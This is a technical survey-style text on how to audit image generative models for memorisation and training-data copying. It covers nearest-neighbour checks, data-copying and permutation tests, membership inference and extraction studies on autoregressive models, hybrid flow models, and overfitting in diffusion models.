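Using more networks doesn't necessarily catch every kind of flaw. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) argues that networks trained to recognise content may suppress small irregularities in texture, which are often the best clue that an image is generated. The averaged ratio also has FID's original weakness, because it uses the training set as its reference. A generator that reproduced that set would score close to zero, far better than the score of 1 that real, unseen photographs get.

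## Testing whether a model copies its training images

FID and similar scores can't detect copying, so an auditor has to compare individual samples with individual training images. The usual method is a nearest-neighbour panel, a figure that shows a few samples next to their closest training images. If each pair looks clearly different, readers tend to conclude that the model hasn't memorised its data.

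### Why nearest-neighbour panels miss most overfitting

Most nearest-neighbour panels measure closeness by the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which can change a lot when an image shifts slightly. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28 window from the top left corner of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then moved the window down and to the right by one to four pixels and looked up the nearest original crop. In one of their examples, a two-pixel shift made a different picture the nearest neighbour, although the image looked almost the same. A generator that reproduced its training images with a slight shift could therefore pass the check. Larger training sets make this problem worse because they contain more pictures that might be closer.

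When an image contains fine detail, a small shift can produce a copy that is far from the original in pixel distance. Suppose an image consists of black and white stripes, each two pixels wide. Shifting it by two pixels across the stripes turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the shifted copy is as far from the original as an image can be. A plain mid-grey rectangle is only half as far away.

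Panels also show very few samples. If 1% of a model's output is copied, a panel of 20 random samples has an 82% chance of containing no copies.

Theis and colleagues suggest showing several neighbours and using a perceptual distance. Neither method detects a model that overfits without copying. For example, Arora and Zhang's face GAN produced repeated faces that did not match any training photograph.

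### Pixel, perceptual and copy-detection distances

Pixel distance works best for finding exact copies of small images. It must be calibrated against the distances to other nearby training images, because a blurry or low-contrast sample is fairly close to many of them. Stein and colleagues used this calibrated distance to find copies on CIFAR-10, but found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. On ImageNet and bedrooms, they did find samples that reproduced the content of a training image without matching its pixels. Fewer than 0.5% of samples from DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, were close reproductions of this kind. They recommend the calibrated distance over the automated memorisation scores they tested, although it takes manual work and tuning.

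Perceptual distances compare two images using features from a network that recognises what an image contains. They change little when an image shifts slightly, but two different photographs of the same breed of dog may also be very close, so a test based on these distances can wrongly flag an ordinary new sample as a copy.

Copy-detection networks are designed to distinguish copies of a picture from different pictures. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) count two images as copies only if they come from the same original picture. Their network, SSCD, learns from altered versions of each training picture, including crops, flips, blurs, text or emoji overlays, and composites of two pictures. Training pulls the features of one picture's altered versions together and pushes the features of different pictures apart. Strengthening the push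 between different pictures improved copy detection but made the features worse for classifying ImageNet, so the best features for identifying a category aren't the best for identifying a particular photograph.

SSCD can also match images that are not copies. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large text-to-image dataset, used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates that a simpler method had missed, but SSCD also matched different images that shared a template. A high similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated images of the same kind are.

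### The three-sample data-copying test

Held-out images can supply that baseline. In *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) measure how far each held-out image and each generated image is from its nearest training image. If the model copies, the generated images should usually be closer than the held-out ones.

The test considers every pair of one generated and one held-out image, and counts the pairs in which the generated image is further from the training set. Write $U$ for this count, $m$ for the number of generated images and $n$ for the number of held-out ones. If the model's distribution matches the data, $U$ should be about half of all $mn$ pairs. The standardised score is

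$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

Suppose four held-out images are at distances 4, 6, 7 and 9 from the training set, and four generated ones are at 1, 2, 5 and 8. If each generated image is paired with each held-out one, the generated image is further away in 4 of the 16 pairs. This gives a $Z_U$ of −1.2, which could easily be chance. With 40 images in each set and the same proportion of pairs, $Z_U$ would be −3.8. Meehan and colleagues compare the score with a standard normal distribution and treat large negative values as copying and large positive ones as underfitting.

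A model can copy one kind of image and generate another kind badly, and the two effects may cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore cluster the training images, compute $Z_U$ in each cluster and average the results, weighting each cluster by its share of the held-out images. They call this average $C_T$.

In their first experiments, the model was a set of Gaussians centred on the training points. As the Gaussians became narrower and the samples approached exact copies, $C_T$ fell sharply, while a Fréchet distance and precision and recall hardly changed. They also tested BigGAN on three ImageNet categories. $C_T$ stayed well below zero until they drew BigGAN's codes from almost the full range, and they concluded that its samples were too close to the training images. With only 50 held-out images per category, they could use just three clusters.

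### A model can fail without having seen the training set

Majhi and Bagchi showed in 2026 that a model can get a low $Z_U$ without access to the training images. It can do so by concentrating its samples where real images are densest, since a typical image is close to many real images, including those in the training set.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, demonstrate this with data from a ten-dimensional standard Gaussian. Their model samples from a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, and never receives the training set. Its samples are on average 1.77 from the nearest training point, compared with 2.14 for held-out points. The resulting $Z_U$ is −9.8, which would be overwhelming evidence of copying by the standard normal reference.

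The BigGAN result may have the same cause, since restricting the codes reduces variety and $C_T$ approached zero as the restriction was relaxed. Copying could also produce that pattern, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In 2023, Stein and colleagues replaced the training set with test images that the models could not have memorised, and $C_T$ barely changed. They suspected that it mostly measured a loss of variety rather than copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) defines copying point by point instead of through an average distance, and studies detectors that estimate what share of a model's output is copied, using only the training set and the model's samples.

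### The permutation test

Majhi and Bagchi keep the three sets of images but change what the score is compared with. Their test works with any measure of how much more the samples resemble the training images than the held-out ones. With a count of near-duplicates, it has four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of training and held-out images and a batch of samples. Set a cutoff for near-duplicates, such as a quarter of the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour.
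2. Count the samples within the cutoff of a training image, and subtract the number within the cutoff of a held-out image.
3. Pool the real images, label a random half of them "training" and the rest "held-out", and recompute the count with the same samples. Repeat this $B$ times.
4. Compute the p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of relabellings that score at least as high as the true labels}}{1 + B}.$$

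If three of 199 relabellings score at least as high as the true labels, $p$ is 4/200, or 0.02. The smallest possible $p$ with 199 relabellings is 1/200, or 0.005.

A model that hasn't memorised anything may favour the kind of image found in its training set, but it should not systematically favour those particular images over others from the same source. The true labels are then no different from random ones, so their score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test is therefore exact, meaning that for any score and any number of images, the probability that such a model gets a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

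The table compares the two tests on the Gaussian data. For the permutation test, Majhi and Bagchi calculated the fraction of samples whose nearest real point was in the training set.

| Model | $Z_U$ | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow, no copying | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Correct width, no copying | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too wide, no copying | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Correct width, 20% copies | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

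The narrow model passes the permutation test because its samples are as close to the held-out points as to the training points. Its $Z_U$ is also far more extreme than that of the model that copies.

The guarantee depends on images having been assigned at random to the training and held-out sets. If the held-out photographs came from a different camera or were compressed differently, a model's outputs could be closer to the training images than to the held-out ones even if the model had memorised nothing. An auditor who receives a finished model often has no random split and has to assume that the two sets are comparable.

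### Results on 29 small generators

Majhi and Bagchi tested 16 diffusion models and 13 variational autoencoders and GANs, all trained on CIFAR-10 or subsets of it. They drew 500 samples from each and counted a sample as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was below the cutoff. The table shows the results for diffusion models, with two counts where they report two runs.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied |
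|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 and 394 | 128 and 130 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| 1,000, trained three times as long | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000, 5,000 or 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Models trained on 100 to 200 images copied heavily, while those trained on 1,000 or more almost never did, although some copying returned with longer training. Majhi and Bagchi classed four models as copying and 24 as not copying, and excluded one marginal model that produced 24 copies. They then ran each test at the 5% significance level, using a random split wherever unused training images were available.

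| Score | Compared with | Copying models flagged (of 4) | Other models flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$ | normal distribution | 4 | 10 |
| Fraction of samples nearest to a training image | relabellings | 4 | 7 |
| $Z_U$ | relabellings | 4 | 5 |
| Near-duplicate count | relabellings | 4 | 0 |

Relabelling alone doesn't solve the problem, since the second score still flagged seven models that hadn't copied. Those flags are statistically correct, because the permutation test detects when a model's samples are unusually close to its training images, which can happen without copying. For example, 83.6% of the samples from a GAN trained on 50 images were closer to a training image than to a held-out one, but none was a copy. An auditor who wants to detect copying, not overfitting in general, needs a score that counts only near-duplicates.

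The near-duplicate count's perfect record slightly overstates its accuracy, because Majhi and Bagchi also used its cutoff rule to decide which models had really copied. A different definition of a copy might have given a less perfect result.

None of the 13 autoencoders and GANs produced a copy, even with as few as 50 training images. Majhi and Bagchi say this is because a diffusion model's ideal solution reproduces the training points, whereas a GAN only has to match a distribution. But a GAN's ideal solution also reproduces the training set, so the difference probably comes from how close training gets each kind of model to its ideal solution.

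These networks were very small, with 3.9 million parameters for the diffusion models and 1.2 million for each GAN generator or autoencoder decoder, and all the images were 32 by 32 pixels. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generated about a million images per architecture on CIFAR-10 and extracted near-copies of training images from three GANs. GANs can therefore copy training images, and 500 samples may be too few to detect this.

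### What a non-rejection leaves open

A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test didn't detect copying; the model may still have copied some images. To find out how much copying the test can detect, Majhi and Bagchi took a model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 samples with slightly noisy training images. The near-duplicate count detected ten copies in every trial and five copies in most trials. The fraction of samples nearest to a training image became reliable only at around 50 copies.

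Such decisions can be close. The marginal diffusion model had made 24 copies, but a variant of the near-duplicate count that combines all smaller cutoffs gave a p-value of 0.055 when the held-out images came from the official test set. With a random split, the p-value was 0.02.

Finding no copies in 500 samples is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a copying rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a million generated images would include about 6,000 copies. A comparison also misses copies of any training images it leaves out. Majhi and Bagchi compared samples with at most 2,000 training images, to limit computation. If a tenth of a model's samples were copies, spread evenly over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 500 samples would include about 50 copies. Only about two of them would match one of those 2,000 images.

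A pixel cutoff misses looser copies too. Majhi and Bagchi generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image diffusion model, using 1,826 prompts known to trigger memorised images. Only 39 of the results were pixel-level copies, and most reproduced the layout of the original instead. Detecting these takes SSCD, whose similarity scores also need a baseline. Majhi and Bagchi tested whether images generated from a caption were more similar to that caption's own photograph than to random photographs. Of 2,365 photographs that the model hadn't memorised, the test wrongly flagged 596 as memorised, because the caption describes the photograph and some similarity is inevitable.

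A better baseline is the similarity between other unmemorised photographs and the images generated from their own captions. With this baseline and a false-discovery rate of 5%, the audit confirmed 36 of 61 known memorised images when it used the typical similarity of each image's generations. Using the highest similarity instead confirmed about 46, because the model reproduced some images only occasionally.

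### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set, which is a different question from whether the model copies that image. A model may assign a training photograph a suspiciously high probability but never generate anything like it. An auditor can then establish from that probability that the photograph was used for training, even though checking the samples would not reveal it.

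*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading method, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, some with the image being tested and some without it. The attacker then fits one Gaussian to the image's scores under the first group and another to its scores under the second, and calculates which Gaussian makes the target model's score for the image more likely. Van den Burg and Williams' per-image memorisation score also compares an image's scores under models trained with and without it.

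Researchers usually report the share of training images an attack detects when it wrongly flags a fixed share of other images, often 1%. At that rate, random guessing would detect 1% of the training images. Even a strong attack can be misleading when few of the candidates are training images. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training set, an attack that detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 training images and 99 others.

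An auditor can compute an image's probability directly with a flow or autoregressive model, and an autoregressive model also gives a separate probability for each pixel or token. With a GAN, the auditor has to search for a latent code that reproduces the image or use the discriminator, if it was saved. BigGAN's discriminator classified nearly all the training images as real, but also about half of the validation images, so relying on it alone would wrongly flag far too many images as training data.

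GANs still leak some information about their training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* trained 256 GANs, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and applied the likelihood ratio attack. When the attack wrongly flagged 0.1% of other images, it detected fewer than 30% of the GANs' training images, compared with 50% for diffusion models.

### Attacks on image autoregressive models

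*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested three families of autoregressive model trained on ImageNet. VAR predicts an image's tokens from coarse to fine resolution, and RAR predicts them one at a time. MAR generates its tokens with a small diffusion module and doesn't output their probabilities. All three learned to generate images with and without a category label, and the main attack on VAR and RAR uses the difference between their predictions with and without the label.

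The table shows the share of training images detected when 1% of validation images are wrongly flagged as training images. The tailored attacks are the strongest available for each model, and the shared attack uses only the ordinary training loss.

| Model | Kind | Tailored attack | Shared attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 | autoregressive | 3.05% | 1.50% |
| VAR-d30 | autoregressive | 94.57% | 4.95% |
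| RAR-XXL | autoregressive | 49.80% | 5.73% |
| MAR-H | autoregressive with diffusion module | 3.40% | 1.61% |
| SiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 6.38% | 0.95% |

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models leak more than diffusion models, partly because they output probabilities. MAR's low figures support this, as does the shared attack's failure to beat chance against the diffusion models. However, size also matters a great deal. VAR-d16, which has 310 million parameters to VAR-d30's 2.1 billion, leaked less than SiT-XL/2 under the tailored attacks. The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the largest autoregressive models were on average two to three times the size of the diffusion models, and training length and tokeniser also differed.

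To test whether a whole collection of images was used in training, an auditor can pool weak evidence from many of them. This method, called dataset inference, also needs held-out images from the same distribution. It required four images for VAR-d30 and at least 200 for diffusion models of similar quality.

Attacks that try to identify training images can fail even when the model gives exact probabilities. Rossi and colleagues trained 64 copies of PixelCNN++, a pixel-level autoregressive model, on CIFAR-10. When their attacks wrongly flagged 0.1% of images outside the training set, they detected 0.10–0.11% of the training images, about as many as guessing would. These models had made only 50 passes over the data, compared with 5,000 in the original implementation, and probably hadn't memorised much. None of these studies tested an invertible flow, although its exact density would allow the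 same kind of attack.

### Extracting training images

Kowalczuk and colleagues also recovered training images from the autoregressive models. For each training image, they gave the model all the correct tokens and measured, in a single pass, how well it predicted each token from those before it. They kept the five best-predicted images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, gave the model only the first part of each, and let it generate the rest. They counted an image as extracted if the result had an SSCD similarity of at least 0.75 to the original.

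Researchers extracted 698 training images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, but none from smaller versions of these models. Five of the images came from both VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL. Many of the extracted images had unusual backgrounds, which may have been a cue for which photograph to complete.

Because the attack supplies part of the picture, a model might complete a common scene correctly without having memorised it. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked for this with validation images and extracted none, so the recovered images are good evidence of memorisation, though not that the model would generate these photographs in normal use, when nobody supplies the beginning. The numbers are also hard to compare with those for diffusion models, because an earlier attack on those models started from the caption alone and had to generate 175 million images to find 50 memorised ones. The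 figure of 698 for VAR-d30 is probably an underestimate, since the attack covered only 5,000 of more than a million training images.

Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, repeated the attack with the same code and extracted 672 images from VAR-d30 and 75 from RAR-XXL. The RAR-XXL count is about twice the original. They attribute the difference to the first experiment's distributed computing setup skipping some images. Small counts like these are therefore only rough estimates.

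Kasliwal and colleagues then looked for neurons that respond much more strongly to one training image than to the others. Halving the weights of the top 10% of these neurons in VAR-d30 cut the number of extracted images from 672 to 110 and worsened FID from 1.97 to 2.58. In RAR-XXL, halving the weights of the top 5% cut the number of extracted images from 75 to 26 but worsened FID from 1.48 to 5.12. Part of the reduction in RAR-XXL may come from damage to the model, since a worse generator completes every image less accurately.

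## Judging hybrids and diffusion models

Tests for copying need only samples, so they work on any generator. Likelihood tests need a density, which hybrid and diffusion models can provide, but often only as a bound, an estimate, or the density of a slightly different model from the one that generates the images.

### Invertible layers inside a decoder

The Flow-GAN hybrid is one fully invertible network trained with both a likelihood loss and an adversarial loss from a critic. In *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) started instead from a variational autoencoder, whose decoder turns a code into an average image and then adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value. They argue that this noise makes the two losses conflict.

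Suppose that the decoder's average image typically differs from a real photograph by 10 levels per pixel value. Maximum likelihood then sets the standard deviation of the noise to 10 levels, and a discriminator easily detects the noisy samples. Adversarial training pushes the noise towards zero and drops the images that the decoder reproduces badly. But reducing the standard deviation from 10 levels to 1 worsens the photograph's likelihood score by about 68 bits per dimension.

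The remedy is a small flow $f$ between the decoder and the image. The decoder and its Gaussian noise now work in a feature space, and the inverse of $f$ turns features into pixels. Since $f$ learns along with the rest, simple noise in feature space can become structured variation in the image. An encoder $q(z \mid x)$ supplies a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(f(x) \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

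The last term is the usual change-of-variables correction for $f$. The flow adds only 1.4% to the number of weights, and Lucas and colleagues narrowed the generator slightly to compensate.

The table gives their results on held-out CIFAR-10 images. All the likelihood scores are upper bounds on bits per dimension. They computed the GAN's bound by freezing its generator and fitting an encoder and a noise level.

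| Model | Training | Bits per dimension | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | adversarial | 7.0 | 6.8 | 31.4 |
| Gaussian decoder | likelihood | 4.4 | 2.0 | 171.0 |
| Gaussian decoder | both | 4.4 | 5.1 | 58.6 |
| Decoder with flow | likelihood | 3.5 | 3.0 | 112.0 |
| Decoder with flow | both | 3.9 | 7.1 | 28.0 |

The full hybrid beats the GAN on both sample scores and beats the ordinary autoencoder on likelihood, so the invertible layers reduce the conflict. They don't remove it, because adding the adversarial loss to the decoder with a flow still worsens likelihood by 0.4 bits per dimension, or about 1,200 bits per image.

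Improved versions show the same trade-off. One reached an FID of 17.2, better than a strong GAN's 21.7, with a likelihood score of 3.8 bits per dimension. Another matched Real NVP's 3.5 bits per dimension, but its FID was 28.9. On 64-by-64 ImageNet, where Lucas and colleagues didn't retune the model, it scored 4.90 bits per dimension, compared with Glow's 3.81.

The likelihood and the sample scores also apply to slightly different distributions, because the likelihood includes the decoder's Gaussian noise, while the samples are the decoder's average output without noise. A low FID and a good likelihood therefore don't show that a single distribution has both. If such a hybrid had a large train–test gap, the encoder could be the cause, as it probably was in VAE-50.

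### Exact densities for clean images

Similarly, in modern flows, the model that gives the density differs from the one that generates the images. Ruscio and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on CIFAR-10 with iTARFlow, which trains on noised images and then denoises its samples.

| Training noise | Images scored | Invertible | FID | FLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | direct output | yes | 40.83 | 23.21 |
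| 0.05 | before denoising | yes | 48.34 | 10.05 |
| 0.05 | after denoising | no | 6.72 | 8.22 |

Only the denoised images have a good FID, and the flow's density doesn't apply to them.

Normalizing flow maps, which use no discriminator, are designed to produce clean images and their density in a single invertible pass. One version learns to map Gaussian noise to images at many noise levels, including very low ones, and maximises the likelihood at each level. Ruscio and colleagues prove that the negative log-likelihood, averaged over noise levels, has a lower bound. A model therefore can't reduce it without limit by concentrating density in ever-thinner spikes, because those spikes fit the noisier images badly.

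Their image comparisons use FID, FLD and similar sample scores instead of bits per dimension, so they don't show how the new training affected held-out likelihood. The floor applies only to the average over noise levels, so anyone who computes the density of clean images should still add dequantisation noise to the pixels first.

An experiment on molecules suggests that an exact density can still be a poor one. Physics gives the correct relative probability of each molecular shape, so researchers can reweight a model's samples by the ratio of the correct probability to the model's density. Ruscio and colleagues did this for a chain of three alanine units, using one version of a model trained on likelihoods and another trained by regression. The two versions produced similar samples before reweighting. Afterwards, the error in the distribution of energies was 0.15 for the likelihood-trained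 version and 0.54 for the regression-trained one. They attribute the difference to better likelihoods in the first version. Nobody can run this check on photographs, because their true probabilities are unknown.

### A likelihood model as its own discriminator

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025), or DDO, applies a GAN's loss to an existing likelihood-based model without adding a second network. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and draws "fake" images from it. The model being tuned, $p_\theta$, then defines a discriminator, which *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) writes as

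$$d_\theta(x) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x) + p_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training raises $d_\theta$ on real images and lowers it on the frozen model's samples. With unlimited capacity and data, the best $p_\theta$ is the true distribution. With a finite training set, the best solution is again the memorising baseline.

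An FID measured after fine-tuning doesn't reveal what happened to the likelihood, but the loss itself limits the damage. At the start, $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the loss is $2\log 2$, or 1.39 nats. For real images, the loss is the average of

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right) \ge \log p_{\text{ref}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

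As long as the total loss stays at or below its starting value, the average log-likelihood of those images can't have fallen by more than 1.39 nats, which is less than 0.001 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Purely adversarial training of a flow doesn't limit how far the log-likelihood can fall.

The guarantee covers only the images on which the loss was computed, so held-out likelihood could fall while training likelihood rises. If the program multiplies the log-ratio by 0.01, the permitted drop in log-likelihood grows to 139 nats. Repeating the procedure with a new frozen copy allows a further drop each time. Diffusion models provide only bounds or estimates of the likelihood, so the inequality does not strictly apply to them.

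Tuning can greatly change a model's samples without a large gain in likelihood. Suppose that tuning improves every real image by 0.01 bits per dimension and worsens every sample from the frozen model by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, each change is about 21 nats per image, which is enough to bring the tuning loss down to about one billionth. The tuned model would almost never produce images like the frozen model's samples, although its likelihood would barely change. Judging such a model requires both a sample score and the held-out likelihood before and after tuning.

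### What a diffusion model lets an assessor compute

During training, the program mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\xi$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\xi,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. The network predicts the noise, or equivalently the clean image, and the squared error of its prediction is the denoising loss. Like a flow's loss, this applies equally to training and held-out images, so an assessor can compute a train–test gap.

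If the noise levels are weighted correctly, the denoising loss on held-out images is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) cites this bound as the formal reason for stopping training where the test loss is lowest. Training code often uses other weights, so the loss it reports isn't necessarily a likelihood bound.

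A diffusion model can also generate images deterministically, by moving each point of noise along a velocity field $v$ until it becomes an image. The log-density along the path changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(x_t) = -\nabla \cdot v(x_t, t).$$

The divergence on the right measures how fast nearby points spread apart. Adding up the changes along the path from noise to image gives the image's log-likelihood, much as a flow adds up the log-determinants of its layers.

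The divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of the velocity's Jacobian matrix $J$, and computing each entry separately takes too long. Programs therefore estimate the sum by averaging $e^\top J e$ over random vectors $e$ with entries of 1 or −1. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) has a diagonal sum of 6. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 10 and 2, which average to 6. The likelihood of an image is then an estimate, with error from both the random vectors and the finite number of steps. Ruscio and colleagues say this computation is why exact densities are hard to get from diffusion models.

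The estimate applies to the deterministic sampler. With the same network, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step or strengthens the influence of a label or caption may produce a different distribution.

Following the sampler's path backwards turns an image into a code of the same size. The sampler can then reproduce any photograph from its code, apart from numerical error. Successful reconstruction is therefore not evidence of generalisation, just as it isn't for a flow.

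### The delay before copying

Diffusion models are well suited to testing whether a widening train–test gap means copying, because their ideal solution on a finite dataset is known exactly and reproduces the training images. A researcher can save checkpoints throughout training and check the loss and samples at each one.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found that good samples appear well before copies during training. The time needed to produce good samples hardly depended on the number of training images, while the time before memorisation began grew in proportion to it. Suppose that with 1,000 training images, good samples appear after 50,000 steps and copies after 200,000. With 10,000 images, copying would start at about two million steps. A large dataset can therefore prevent copying in practice, even though the best solution to the training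 objective hasn't changed.

This result supports the usual advice to stop training when the validation loss stops falling, but it mainly concerns outright copies of training images. More recent experiments tested for weaker forms of dependence on those images and found them earlier in training.

### Samples that lean towards the training data

Garnier-Brun and colleagues used a setup like Bonnaire's, with 32-by-32-pixel greyscale celebrity faces. They trained 15 diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and generated images from each with identical noise. An ideal denoiser depends only on the distribution of faces, so models that have learned nothing specific to their own training sets should turn the same noise into the same face.

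At first, the models' outputs became more alike, but they began to diverge while the test loss was still falling. By the time the loss reached its minimum, some samples had features that closely resembled those of their nearest training faces. But at every checkpoint, fewer than one sample in a thousand on average counted as a copy under the distance-ratio rule that Buchanan and colleagues also used.

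The test loss misses this bias for a reason that is easiest to see with squared error. For a noisy input, write $m$ for the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, and $\hat m$ for the network's prediction. Then

$$\|x_0 - \hat m\|^2 = \|x_0 - m\|^2 + \|m - \hat m\|^2 + 2\,(x_0 - m)\cdot(m - \hat m).$$

For new images, the last term averages to zero because the network can't determine which clean image was used. For training images, the network can lower the last term by shifting its output towards images it has memorised. The test loss keeps falling as long as $\hat m$ gets closer to $m$ overall, whichever images the remaining errors are biased towards. The train–test gap includes the last term, so the gap can widen while the test loss is still falling. Garnier-Brun and colleagues derive the equivalent split for the loss in their synthetic experiments.

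The synthetic data are sequences of 16 symbols from a tree-shaped grammar, whose ideal denoiser can be computed. With 12,000 training sequences, the networks learned short-range patterns first, and networks trained on different data gave similar outputs. They then began learning longer patterns, for which they had too little data, and filled the gaps with details of their own training sequences. This biased phase brought them closer to the ideal denoiser and to their training data at the same time. The phase was longer with 5,000 sequences, and the bias was negligible with 70,000.

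The effect can occur without neural networks. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also tested a distribution that spreads probability around each stored sequence, with one parameter controlling how tightly the probability clusters. At the value with the lowest test loss, its samples were already too close to the stored sequences. The blurred memorising baseline that beat Flow-GAN's adversarial model is an extreme example for images. Choosing its blur by held-out likelihood would give its best possible score, but every sample would still be a training image with added noise.

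These experiments show that bias can appear before the test loss starts to rise. Because they used small datasets and low resolutions, they do not show how much bias a large commercial model has.

### Overfitting the loss while making new images

Kaiser and Kollmann studied much larger networks, the EDM2 family on ImageNet and its predecessor EDM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At each noise level, they measured how far the reconstruction error on validation images exceeded that on training images, as a fraction of the training error. This gap widened during training and was larger for larger networks and smaller datasets. With enough training, the validation error itself also rose, which is the standard definition of overfitting.

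With longer training, the model got worse at denoising unseen photographs, but its samples did not deteriorate in the same way. Kaiser and Kollmann took the model's predictions of the clean image at intermediate steps of generation and compared their DINOv2 features with those of the 20 nearest training and validation images of the same category. As training continued, the predictions became relatively closer to the training images, but their similarity to the validation images did not fall.

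This is possible because the two tests give the network different inputs. The loss uses real images with added noise, while a sampler starts from pure noise and feeds the network its own intermediate results. Kaiser and Kollmann found that predictions from these intermediate results occupied a different part of feature space from predictions for noised photographs from either the training or the validation set.

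In the kernel model that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues study, the training loss can be near zero without the model copying its training images. The denoiser has a narrow bump around each training image, but a sampler that starts from noise hardly ever meets these bumps. The samples are still poor, because fitting the bumps makes the model lose the correlations between pixels. Overfitting and poor generalisation begin at nearly the same time in this model, and copying comes later. Kaiser and Kollmann also find that overfitting doesn't imply copying, but in their work the samples stay good. Their result is the better guide to image quality because it comes from real networks, whereas the kernel model can generate only a Gaussian approximation to the data.

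When Kaiser and Kollmann retrained EDM on CIFAR-10 conditioned on finer and finer categories, the gap grew and moved towards higher noise levels. Finer categories contain fewer images, so the label narrows down which training image the network is denoising. A gap measured without labels could therefore understate the overfitting of a model that people use with detailed captions.

### Where the average gap hides memorisation

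Kaiser and Kollmann also found that the gap appears mostly at intermediate noise levels, so averaging over all levels dilutes it. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) likewise found the ordinary train–validation gap inadequate for tracking memorisation. Rectified flow is a relative of diffusion that mixes an image $x$ and noise $\varepsilon$ as $tx + (1-t)\varepsilon$ and trains a network to predict the direction $x - \varepsilon$.

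Rao and Moyer used membership inference. Their attack mixes an image with several draws of noise, averages the network's predictions so that the noise largely cancels, and measures how far the result is from the image. The attack worked best near $t = 0.5$. If pixel values are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance between the network's input and its target is $t - (1 - t) = 2t - 1$, which is zero at the midpoint. A linear rule cannot use the input to predict the target there, so Rao and Moyer argue that the network relies more on what it has memorised.

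Image complexity distorts this score just as it distorts likelihood. On CIFAR-10 validation images, the rank correlation between the score and compressed file size was 0.86. Rao and Moyer corrected for complexity by dividing each score by the image's JPEG file size. The table shows the share of training images that the attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of images outside the training set.

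| Dataset | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.05% | 27.88% |
| SVHN | 1.54% | 16.46% |
| TinyImageNet | 5.33% | 50.03% |

Without the correction, an auditor might have concluded that these models retained almost nothing about individual images. Memorisation was also detectable before FID stabilised, so waiting for FID to stabilise is a poor stopping rule where privacy matters. Training less often on intermediate mixtures slowed memorisation without worsening FID. These results do not show that the models generated copies of training images.

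### What carries over to other generators

The conclusion that transfers best to flows and autoregressive models is that a model with the lowest validation loss can still be biased towards its training data. The blurred memorising baseline, which has an exact density, shows why, and van den Burg and Williams found that variational autoencoders memorised before any visible gap opened between training and validation loss. Rao and Moyer's correction should also transfer, since image complexity affects exact likelihoods too.

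The timing is less likely to transfer. Bonnaire and colleagues found the proportional delay in networks that learn to denoise, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues leave open whether autoregressive models have a similar biased phase. To test this, someone would have to save checkpoints of a flow or an autoregressive model throughout training and check each one for copies.

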